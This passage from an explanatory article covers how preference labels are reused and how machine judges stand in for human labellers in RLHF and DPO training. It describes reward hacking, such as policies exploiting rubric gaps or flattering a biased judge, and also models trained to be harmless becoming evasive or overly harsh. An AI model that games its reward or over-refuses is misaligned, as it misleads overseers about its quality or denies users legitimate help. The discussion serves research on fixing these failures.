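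Those maximums come from different languages and training arrangements. The 1.7-point gain was in Danish, with all seven languages trained together, and training on EuroLLM's own text in that setting gained 1.1 points. Across the seven languages, joint training gained an average of about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own text and 0.2 with Aya's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the text matters more than its quality. But Aya is a smaller model that scored lower than EuroLLM in every language they tested, so its answers may simply have been worse.

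The researchers also tried having the model generate new answers continuously while it trained on Danish. Its score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started, whereas training on a fixed set of its own answers raised the score by about 0.6. The researchers suspect that continuous training amplified the reward model's biases. They call the result suggestive, and the continuous version had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from.

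### The evidence on fresh human labels

Almost none of these experiments asked people to judge a model's new answers. In Tang and colleagues' online method and Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, the judge of the new text was trained only on the original comparisons. Their results are evidence that old labels can be more useful when a model keeps generating new text. Sun and colleagues' judge was meant to replace people, so their experiments come closer to simulating buying new labels.

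Ziegler and colleagues used human labelers, but their comparison of online and offline labels was inconclusive. The other direct experience comes from teams that collected labels in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* traces the practice to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who hoped to fix a reward model that was unreliable on high-scoring answers because its training data contained too few of them. Weekly rounds would supply more of these answers but also enlarge the dataset, so an improvement from one week to the next could come from fresher text or from more labels.

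The 2025 study simulated such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the large reward model chose the better answer to each. A smaller reward model then learned from these choices and guided the next policy. The policies had 410 million parameters, and most of the small reward models had 70 million.

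After the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model collapsed, and their scores from the large reward model turned negative. By the fourth round, policies at similar distances kept positive scores. Training the small reward model on all 4,000 comparisons worked best, but training it on only the latest 1,000 also worked much better than the first round had, with the same amount of data. This is the study's best evidence that labels on newer text are more useful than labels on the starting model's text.

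The study doesn't show whether buying labels in rounds is the better use of a budget. It compares the simulated team's results in the fourth round, by which point the team had paid for 4,000 comparisons, with its results in the first, when it had paid for 1,000. It doesn't include a team that buys all 4,000 at once on the starting model's text. Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels of that kind reduce over-optimisation, so some of the improvement might have come without any new text from the model.

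The study also found that new labels couldn't always correct a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that over-optimised twice never recovered, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the SFT model every round was the safest choice, and Bai and colleagues had done the same. This approach keeps the labels but discards the previous policy, so it takes more compute.

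Simulated judges could make fresh labels look more useful than they are, because they label the same pair of answers the same way every time, whereas people often disagree about two answers from the same well-trained policy. But simulated judges may also miss what people would notice first. If a policy learns a new way to sound helpful without being helpful, a reward model trained on older human choices may score it highly, and an experiment that treats those scores as the truth will record an improvement. Google DeepMind's simulated comparison of offline, batched and online RLHF has the same limitation.

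A direct test would give two teams the same number of human labels. One team would use them all on the starting model's answers, and the other would divide them among successive models. A separate group of people would judge the final results. At $3.75 per comparison, 20,000 labels for each team would cost $150,000 in total. Ziegler and colleagues' experience suggests that one run of each method wouldn't be enough. The first team could reuse its labels in every run, but the second would need new ones each time, so three runs of each method would cost about $300,000.

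## Can labels collected for one model be reused for another?

Labels on one model's answers often remain useful for training the next model. The usual way to reuse them is to train a reward model on them once and use it to score later models' answers. A team can also train on the old comparisons directly, giving more weight to those whose answers resemble the current model's. Neither approach adds new human judgments, so both depend on the old labels already containing what the new model needs to learn.

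### One reward model, many rounds of new text

Iterative DPO runs DPO several times, and each time the latest policy writes the answers. Dong and colleagues used it with a single reward model, trained on public preference data and never updated. They began with an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and ran three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. It writes half of them at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random.
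2. The reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt become a pair.
3. DPO trains the policy on the pairs from every round so far, with the SFT model as the reference.
4. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round.

Three rounds produce up to 60,000 pairs. Having people compare all 60,000 at $3.75 each would have cost $225,000, and people would first have had to find the best and worst answers in each set.

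The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts with no such correction.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |

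When the team used its own reward model, iterative DPO clearly beat offline DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports a consistent advantage, but notes that generating and judging new answers in every round takes a lot of compute.

Iterative DPO did worse than offline DPO on AlpacaEval when UltraRM-13B was the reward model. UltraRM-13B had a stronger bias toward long answers and was weaker on reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that repeated rounds amplified the length bias even with their own reward model. Subtracting a small amount from an answer's score for each character it contained made answers about 40% shorter and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost seven points. It lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by the same amount, perhaps because that benchmark's judge is also biased toward long answers.

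### Weighting the old comparisons

A team that has kept its comparisons can retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each old comparison's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

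The weight measures how much more likely the current policy is to write this pair than the policy that originally wrote it. On average, the weighted loss over old comparisons equals the ordinary loss over comparisons of the current policy's own answers. With the answer shares before and after training from the business-plan example, two old comparisons would have these weights:

$$\text{good against flattering:}\quad \frac{0.31}{0.29}\times\frac{0.59}{0.01} \approx 63$$

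$$\text{good against plain:}\quad \frac{0.31}{0.29}\times\frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.15$$

Weighting is useful because a reward model is usually too simple to score every answer correctly. Without weights, it fits the old policy's common answers best, and even unlimited labels wouldn't change that. Weighting shifts its errors towards answers that the current policy no longer produces.

But weighting can't add information. Of the 1,000 old comparisons in the example, only about six compare a good answer with a flattering one. After weighting, those six together count as much as about 365 ordinary comparisons, so one careless label among them can skew the result a lot.

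The weights are far more extreme for real answers. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 21,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reduced the differences between weights, mainly by raising the weights to the power 0.001. This would turn the 63 above into 1.004, which is almost no correction, although more of the correction remains when weights differ by many powers of ten.

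They alternated between PPO and retraining the reward model on the weighted comparisons. After each retraining, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. Gains on chatbot prompts were only about three points. A large reward model labeled the training comparisons and judged the final outputs, but the summary results were similar when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, did both.

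It is less clear how much of this came from the weights. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Most of the gain from the first retraining therefore seems to come from letting the policy change more.

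### Weighting inside DPO

The importance weight requires the probabilities that the original policy gave to its answers. A team using a public dataset often can't get these, since many different models may have written the text. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, use only the current policy's probabilities. Their method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

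is the typical probability of a token in the answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Averaging over tokens keeps the weights from becoming as extreme as importance weights. If tokens in both answers have a typical probability of 0.6, the pair's weight is 0.36. If the rejected answer's tokens have a typical probability of only 0.1, the weight drops to 0.06.

Even a model's own answers would get low weights on prompts where it is less certain of its wording. To correct this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token drawn from the model at the same point. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a weight based on the current policy alone is an exact correction only if the original policy was equally likely to write every answer. The weight is therefore a rule of thumb, though it takes little compute.

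On UltraFeedback's existing pairs, weighting the pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs each. Weighting by the rejected answer alone worked about as well, but weighting by the preferred answer alone was usually worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever write does more harm than good.

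*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO without weighting the old pairs. In its experiment, the adapted reward model sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set.

### Mixing old and new answers

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, weighting raised scores by four to six points, but new answers raised them far more. Each model wrote five answers to every prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth, and GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six. Plain DPO on pairs from these answers reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama-3, about 16 or 17 points above DPO on the old pairs. Adding weighting raised the scores to 42.0% and 45.8%.

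UltraFeedback's original pairs were still useful. Some prompts had produced no usable pair because no answer scored highly enough or the scores were too close. When the team filled these gaps with the original pairs, the win rates rose to 43.1% and 48.6%. For both models, the mixture also beat training only on the model's own answers or only on other models' answers.

These figures may overstate the value of mixing. AlpacaEval compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so training on that model's answers and scores is likely to help on this benchmark in particular. The mixture also needed new labels, since a machine had to judge the new answers.

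### Pairs that nobody has to judge

A team can avoid judging answers by assuming that a larger model's answers are better than a smaller model's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried this with Tülu 3, whose original preference data included answers from strong models and about $10,000 worth of judgments by GPT-4o. They kept Tülu 3's SFT model and prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every preferred answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer.

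Before DPO, the SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The larger Qwen model scored only slightly higher, at 57.5, and the smaller one scored 45.8. After DPO on the two Qwen models' answers, the SFT model reached 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on the original preference data.

A model can learn from answers no better than its own through DPO, which trains on the difference between two answers, but not through imitation. Geng and colleagues showed this with a task in which the only goal was to write more bold section headings. Their starting model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers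 of headings left the starting average almost unchanged.

They also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow, and its skill $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the correct one, so a perfect model has $\alpha = 1$. A student with skill $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with skill $\alpha_c$ to those of a weaker teacher with skill $\alpha_r$. In high dimensions, a suitable amount of training very probably improves the student if

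$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's arrow that points in wrong directions, $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers' arrows, and $\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$ measures how much the two overlap. Suppose the teachers have skills of 0.6 and 0.4 and the student already has 0.8. The first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves as long as the overlap is below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers meet this condition. A student with a skill of 0.99 improves only if the overlap is below about 0.004, which suggests that the method becomes less reliable as the student's skill approaches 1.

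Training a model to prefer a larger model's answers over a smaller one's doesn't always improve it. The Tülu model got worse when the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own. Across 21 pairs of models, results generally improved as the gap in quality between the answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

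The assumption that the larger model's answer is better agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 80.5% of the pairs from the two small models. It is a sensible guide to which answer gets the mathematics right, but a much weaker one to whether people would prefer a blunt answer or a gentle one. The heading experiment also suggests that the pairs don't show the model how far to move in the preferred direction.

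### Moving a reward model to another policy

A reward model that judges well can still be a poor choice for training someone else's policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3's SFT model, with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows the results for all but three deliberately poor reward models. The best-of-16 column shows how well each group chose among 16 of the policy's answers, without any training. The two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't comparable.

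| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, data included Tülu 3's (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, other data only (two models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and were best at choosing among finished answers, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so differences in later training alone can apparently cause this poor result. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, but they didn't show that this explains the PPO results. They also tested only one policy and three Llama-based reward models.

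They advise copying a good reward model's recipe instead of reusing the model itself. A team would train a new reward model on the same comparisons, starting from its own language model. This takes some computing but no new labels, so the labels may transfer well even when the reward model doesn't. Leaderboard scores are a poor guide to choosing a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

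### Starting from public judgments

A new reward model also needs fewer paid comparisons if it first learns from judgments people made elsewhere. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call this preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. After training on these pairs, their models learned from small sets of comparisons on other tasks, such as judging summaries or the ethics of an action.

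With 500 comparisons of the new kind, pretraining clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the benefit was smaller. At $3.75 per comparison, the two sets would cost $1,875 and $18,750, so pretraining helps most when a team can afford very few labels.

The form of the public data mattered too. Askell and colleagues turned each pair in which A beat B into two simpler pairs. In the first, A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad", and in the second, B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". Training on these pairs worked better than training on the original rankings, by about five percentage points with 500 new comparisons and two with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns detailed preferences, such as what Reddit users enjoy, and has to unlearn them when the new task ranks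 answers differently.

These tests show that a reward model can start with fewer labels. Because they all used fixed sets of examples, they don't show whether it stays accurate for longer as the policy changes.

Teams can also reuse public datasets of human ratings, such as Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Malik and colleagues cite HelpSteer2, and a follow-up that added preferences to its ratings, as examples of the high-quality human data behind recent progress in reward models. Dong and colleagues took some of their prompts from the original HelpSteer. Prompts are the easiest part of a dataset to reuse because they don't depend on which model answers them.

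### Flaws that the labellers never saw

None of these methods can detect a flaw that is missing from the old comparisons and that nobody has thought to look for. Suppose the starting model gives a new kind of bad answer once in 100,000 times. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 answers, so there is an 82% chance that none has the flaw. If the reward model mistakenly gives such answers a score of 3, as it did with flattery in the business-plan example, training with $\beta = 0.25$ would make them about 9% of the policy's output.

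Importance weighting wouldn't help, because there would be no comparison to give more weight to. Iterative DPO could make things worse, since the frozen reward model would keep ranking the flawed answers higher in new pairs. Dong and colleagues could correct their reward model's bias toward longer answers because they already suspected it and a program can measure length by counting characters.

An unexpected flaw could still show up in a small sample of new human comparisons. If 9% of answers had the flaw, 200 comparisons (400 answers) would contain about 36 examples of it and cost $750. A team could therefore use its old labels for most of the training and buy a small new batch before each round to check whether the old ones still apply.

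## Can a machine do the judging?

A language model can compare two answers in seconds, so it can judge a policy's new outputs at every training step without waiting for labellers. For summaries and everyday conversation, people have liked models trained on a strong machine judge's preferences at least as much as models trained on human preferences. Developers still need people to decide what the judge should look for and to notice when it keeps rewarding the wrong thing.

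### Written principles in place of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used machine judgments to train an Anthropic assistant to avoid causing harm. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and wrote 16 principles for judging its answers. One is to choose the answer "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

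In the first stage, the model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote its answers. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful in that answer, and next to rewrite the answer to fix the problems. The new version warned that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The team then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

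In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The team gave both to a separate language model as options A and B, along with one of the principles, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. If it gave A 70%, the team labelled A as 70% likely to be better, which worked much better than recording a plain win for A. The process produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which would have cost about $686,000 at $3.75 each. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

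People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models. They judged the models trained on machine labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels.

The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels because the workers who made them had chosen the less harmful answer, which was often the more evasive one, whereas the testers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The mismatch also shows an advantage of machine labels. When a team changes its mind about what makes a good refusal, it can rewrite a principle and have the machine relabel everything. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles after heavily trained models became too harsh or started adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their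 answers to harmful prompts, and the new wording seemed to help.

### Machine labels against human labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human comparisons in RLHF with a model's. To compare the two methods, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one reward model on human choices between existing pairs of answers and another on choices between the same pairs by PaLM 2 L, then a large Google model. They used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy, and human raters judged the results.

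| Human raters' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answer rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were too small to be statistically significant, and raters who compared the two trained policies side by side had no clear favourite. On harmlessness, training on machine labels did significantly better. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which raters tend to like. After a correction for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 61% and 59%, which is still a tie.

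Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The machine figure covers GPT-4's 2023 prices for reading each pair twice, once in each order, and writing a short explanation. The human figure is Google Cloud's rate for reading about 300 words and excludes the cost of training labellers. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs roughly $1 to more than $10, and a machine one less than a cent. At that rate, the 50,000 comparisons that cost $187,500 in the earlier example would cost less than $500 from a machine.

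PaLM 2 L chose the same summary as the human labeller 78% of the time, and Lee and colleagues cite agreement of 73–77% among people on the same dataset. Suppose each person sides with the majority view with the same probability on every pair. If two people agree 73% of the time, each sides with the majority about 84% of the time, and the model must do so about 91% of the time to match individuals as often as it did. If people agree 77% of the time, the figures are about 87% for each person and 88% for the model. On these numbers, the model is at least as good as a typical labeller. However, its test included only pairs on which the human labeller had been very confident, and these are probably easier than average.

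The judge agreed with the human labels less often on Anthropic's conversations, at best 69% of the time for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. But Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers only 63% of the time.

How well a reward model agrees with human labels doesn't fully predict how good the trained policy will be. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices 76% of the time, and the one trained on machine labels only 68%, yet people liked the resulting policies equally. A reward model trained on human labels may gain some of its accuracy by learning the habits of those labellers, which wouldn't necessarily make the policy better for anyone else.

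### A judge at every step

The reward models in that comparison learned from a fixed set of old pairs, so they could go stale whoever had labelled them. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried training without a reward model. In their "direct" version, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The team used an average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability $P$ the judge gives to each:

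$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the weighted score is 7.4, so the policy can be rewarded for an improvement smaller than one point. With the same small model as judge in both cases, raters 60% of the time preferred summaries from the policy trained directly on the judge's scores to those from the policy trained with a reward model. This may be partly because direct scoring avoids a stale reward model, and partly because it avoids the errors introduced by training one.

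*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to DPO. At every step the current policy writes two answers, the judge compares them in both orders, and DPO trains the policy on the result. In human comparisons on Reddit summaries, the online policy beat offline DPO 64% of the time and lost 8%, with the rest ties. It also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness.

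The researchers noticed changes in behaviour after about 256,000 samples. Human judgments of that many pairs would cost $960,000 at $3.75 each, and labellers would have to keep up with the training run. Machine judgments would cost under $2,600, at less than a cent each.

The offline policy trained on human labels of old text, while the online policy trained on a much larger model's labels of new text, so fresh text alone may not explain the difference in results. Guo and colleagues also tried smaller judges. Lee and colleagues had used judges from the same PaLM 2 family, on the same kind of summaries, to measure agreement, so the table combines the two sets of results. The two teams gave their judges slightly different instructions, and another Google model, Gemini Pro, decided the wins in the last column.

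| Judge | Agrees with human choices | Picks the same position after the answers swap places | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% | 35.8% |

Policies trained on fresh labels from the two smaller judges did worse than the policy trained with offline DPO on older human labels. The smallest judge chose by position more than half the time, and averaging over both orders turns those choices into near-ties, from which the policy learns little. Human raters saw a smaller difference than Gemini Pro did, giving the smallest judge's policy 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. Training with any of the three judges still improved on the starting model.

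A judge can be smaller than the policy it helps train, because judging a response is easier than writing one. Feedback from PaLM 2 XS improved the larger PaLM 2 S on helpfulness enough that PaLM 2 S beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

When the judge is much stronger than the policy, developers could skip the comparisons and train the policy to imitate the judge's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that this would often work just as well. It attributes nearly all the benefit of the reinforcement learning step in popular open models to the common practice of having a weaker model write the demonstrations and a stronger one judge the answers.

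Machines may also be better suited to scoring than people, who struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that machines' scores agreed with people more often than machines' choices between two responses did. Training on the scores also gave better results than the online method of Guo and colleagues, at least when GPT-4 Turbo was the evaluator.

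### When the model judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both policy and judge. They started with 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to judge. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate other answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the evaluations whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

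Two rounds of DPO followed. In each, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt, scored each answer out of five, and trained on the best and worst. It scored every answer three times to even out its inconsistencies. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which Yuan and his colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the gain.

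The model also became a better judge. Before it saw any examples of judging, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human rankings, but the last three points required no further human labels. The team tested only one model for a few rounds and expected the gains to level off eventually.

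Self-judging did not improve the model's mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. This isn't surprising, since a model that can't detect a mistake in its own solution won't score the solution lower for it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods generally do poorly in mathematics, and tries having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

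### Judges that explain themselves

Early judges often answered with a single letter. According to Lambert, judges now more commonly reason in writing before they choose, and some developers train judges specifically to do this, as in *J1* (2025). He adds that the leading general models already get a lot of training in judging, so most teams don't need a specially trained judge unless the task depends on private information.

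In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, asking the judge for an explanation before its answer raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Reasoning can also make a judge overconfident. In the Constitutional AI project, a judge that reasoned before answering gave its answer a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on these labels wrote more extreme answers. The team got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%.

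The wording of the instructions can greatly affect how often a model's judgments agree with human ones. The self-rewarding model was tested with two scoring guides. Under the first, it added a point for each quality an answer had, and under the second, it placed the answer in one of five categories. Before any training in judging, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the first guide and 26.6% with the second.

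### Rubrics

A judge that works from a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt, checks each item separately, and the results are easy to turn into a score. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the question about bread that didn't rise, a rubric might give 5 points for naming dead yeast as the likely cause, 3 for suggesting a way to test it and 1 for being brief. A long answer that does the first two scores $8/9 \approx 0.89$. A short one that only explains what yeast is scores $1/9 \approx 0.11$.

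In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric's criteria, using a reference answer as a guide. It labels each one essential, important or optional, and adds "pitfalls" for common mistakes. People, or a stronger model, supply one good answer per question instead of judging new answers.

People can also teach a model what to put in rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for a system that searches for information and writes long reports. People first compare pairs of reports. A model then learns to write a rubric for each question, and is rewarded when the rubric scores the preferred report higher. A machine judge also rewards well-constructed rubrics, so only the comparison part of the reward comes directly from people. The rubrics then score the new reports that the policy writes in training,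 so one set of human comparisons can keep guiding the policy as its text changes.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses written comments as feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, learned to write plans for alignment research experiments, and the same model scored them. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for an expert with limited time, and its comments on a small number of plans corrected Haiku's scoring. It's unclear from the study whether real experts' comments would work as well.

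Letting the policy write its own rubric is riskier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that the model could set a few trivial criteria and meet them all, so the paper also scores the answer against a rubric the model didn't write.

Even a good rubric can reward the wrong behaviour. In the bread example, an answer could score 0.89 and then give three paragraphs of false advice without losing a point, because no criterion covers false advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern on medical and scientific questions. Training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. When the training judge was weak, much of the apparent improvement disappeared once a stronger panel of judges from other model families graded the answers. Training with a stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it.

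The study suggests adding criteria that penalise specific faults, or updating rubrics while the policy trains. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a precision objective, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a form of dropout.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can judge the output instead of a person or a model. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check whether a response follows exact instructions, such as a request for five examples or fewer than 100 words. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit training with such checks for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The checks work equally well on old and new outputs, so the feedback doesn't become outdated as the model changes.

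People's work moves to the start of the process, where someone has to supply or approve the problems, solutions and tests. Yang and colleagues also expect people to keep setting objectives and safety constraints and to carry out independent audits.

A grading system can combine a judge with programmed checks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge marks most criteria as met, partly met or missed. When a criterion has an exact test, the judge only finds the relevant value in the answer, and a program scores it.

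Machine judging can be unreliable even with an answer key. If the answer is a sentence, a model usually has to decide whether it matches the key. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which rewarded a model for correct answers to factual questions, warns that weaker judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct and so train the policy to write them. A program that confirms a diagnosis also can't assess whether the explanation would frighten the patient.

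### Errors that a judge repeats

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, and machine data is the reverse. A large dataset averages out the noise but not the bias.

In the business-plan example, suppose people choose the good answer over the flattering one 72% of the time, while a machine judge always chooses the flattering answer but gets all other comparisons right. On 1,000 such pairs, people would label 720 correctly and the judge would label none correctly. The judge would still do very well in a test on the starting model's text, where flattery is rare. High average agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

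The best-known bias is a preference for long answers, which people share. Guo and colleagues checked for it by comparing answers of similar length, and human raters still scored the online policy highest. They also showed that a developer can counteract the bias. Telling the judge to favour very short answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings fell too, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, but stayed slightly above the starting model's 3.19. Instructions for judges now often mention such biases. For example, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the judge to disregard the answers' length and order, and not to favour certain assistants' names.

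A judge's preference for its own style is harder to correct. Lambert cites evidence that language models prefer their own answers to other models'. Even when the policy writes both answers in a pair, the judge can still favour whichever sounds more like its own writing, so the policy may drift towards the judge's style. A judge from a different model family helps only if the two families write differently, and many models have learned from similar text.

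A judge's values can spread in the same way. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may amplify its judge's biases, and they still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Bai and colleagues argue that written principles at least make the intended values visible, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what values they reflect. That is an advantage, but the researchers admit that they chose their 16 principles ad hoc, and the judge still has to interpret words like "ethical". Anthropic has since experimented with principles written by outside groups, according to Lambert.

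Using a similar judge for evaluation can hide all these problems. If the evaluator also favors long or flattering answers, training will appear to have worked. Yuan and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, which rely heavily on GPT-4's judgments. Their human check agreed with GPT-4, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers did the rating themselves, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. The human tests of RLAIF and online AI feedback are better evidence, but they involved small policies and fairly simple tasks. Guo and colleagues caution that answers from larger models may be harder for a machine to judge, as they are for people.

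Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and expects large projects to add human labels later. He reports that many companies still treat human data as a major competitive advantage, although no published study has established how much human data a broad training programme needs.

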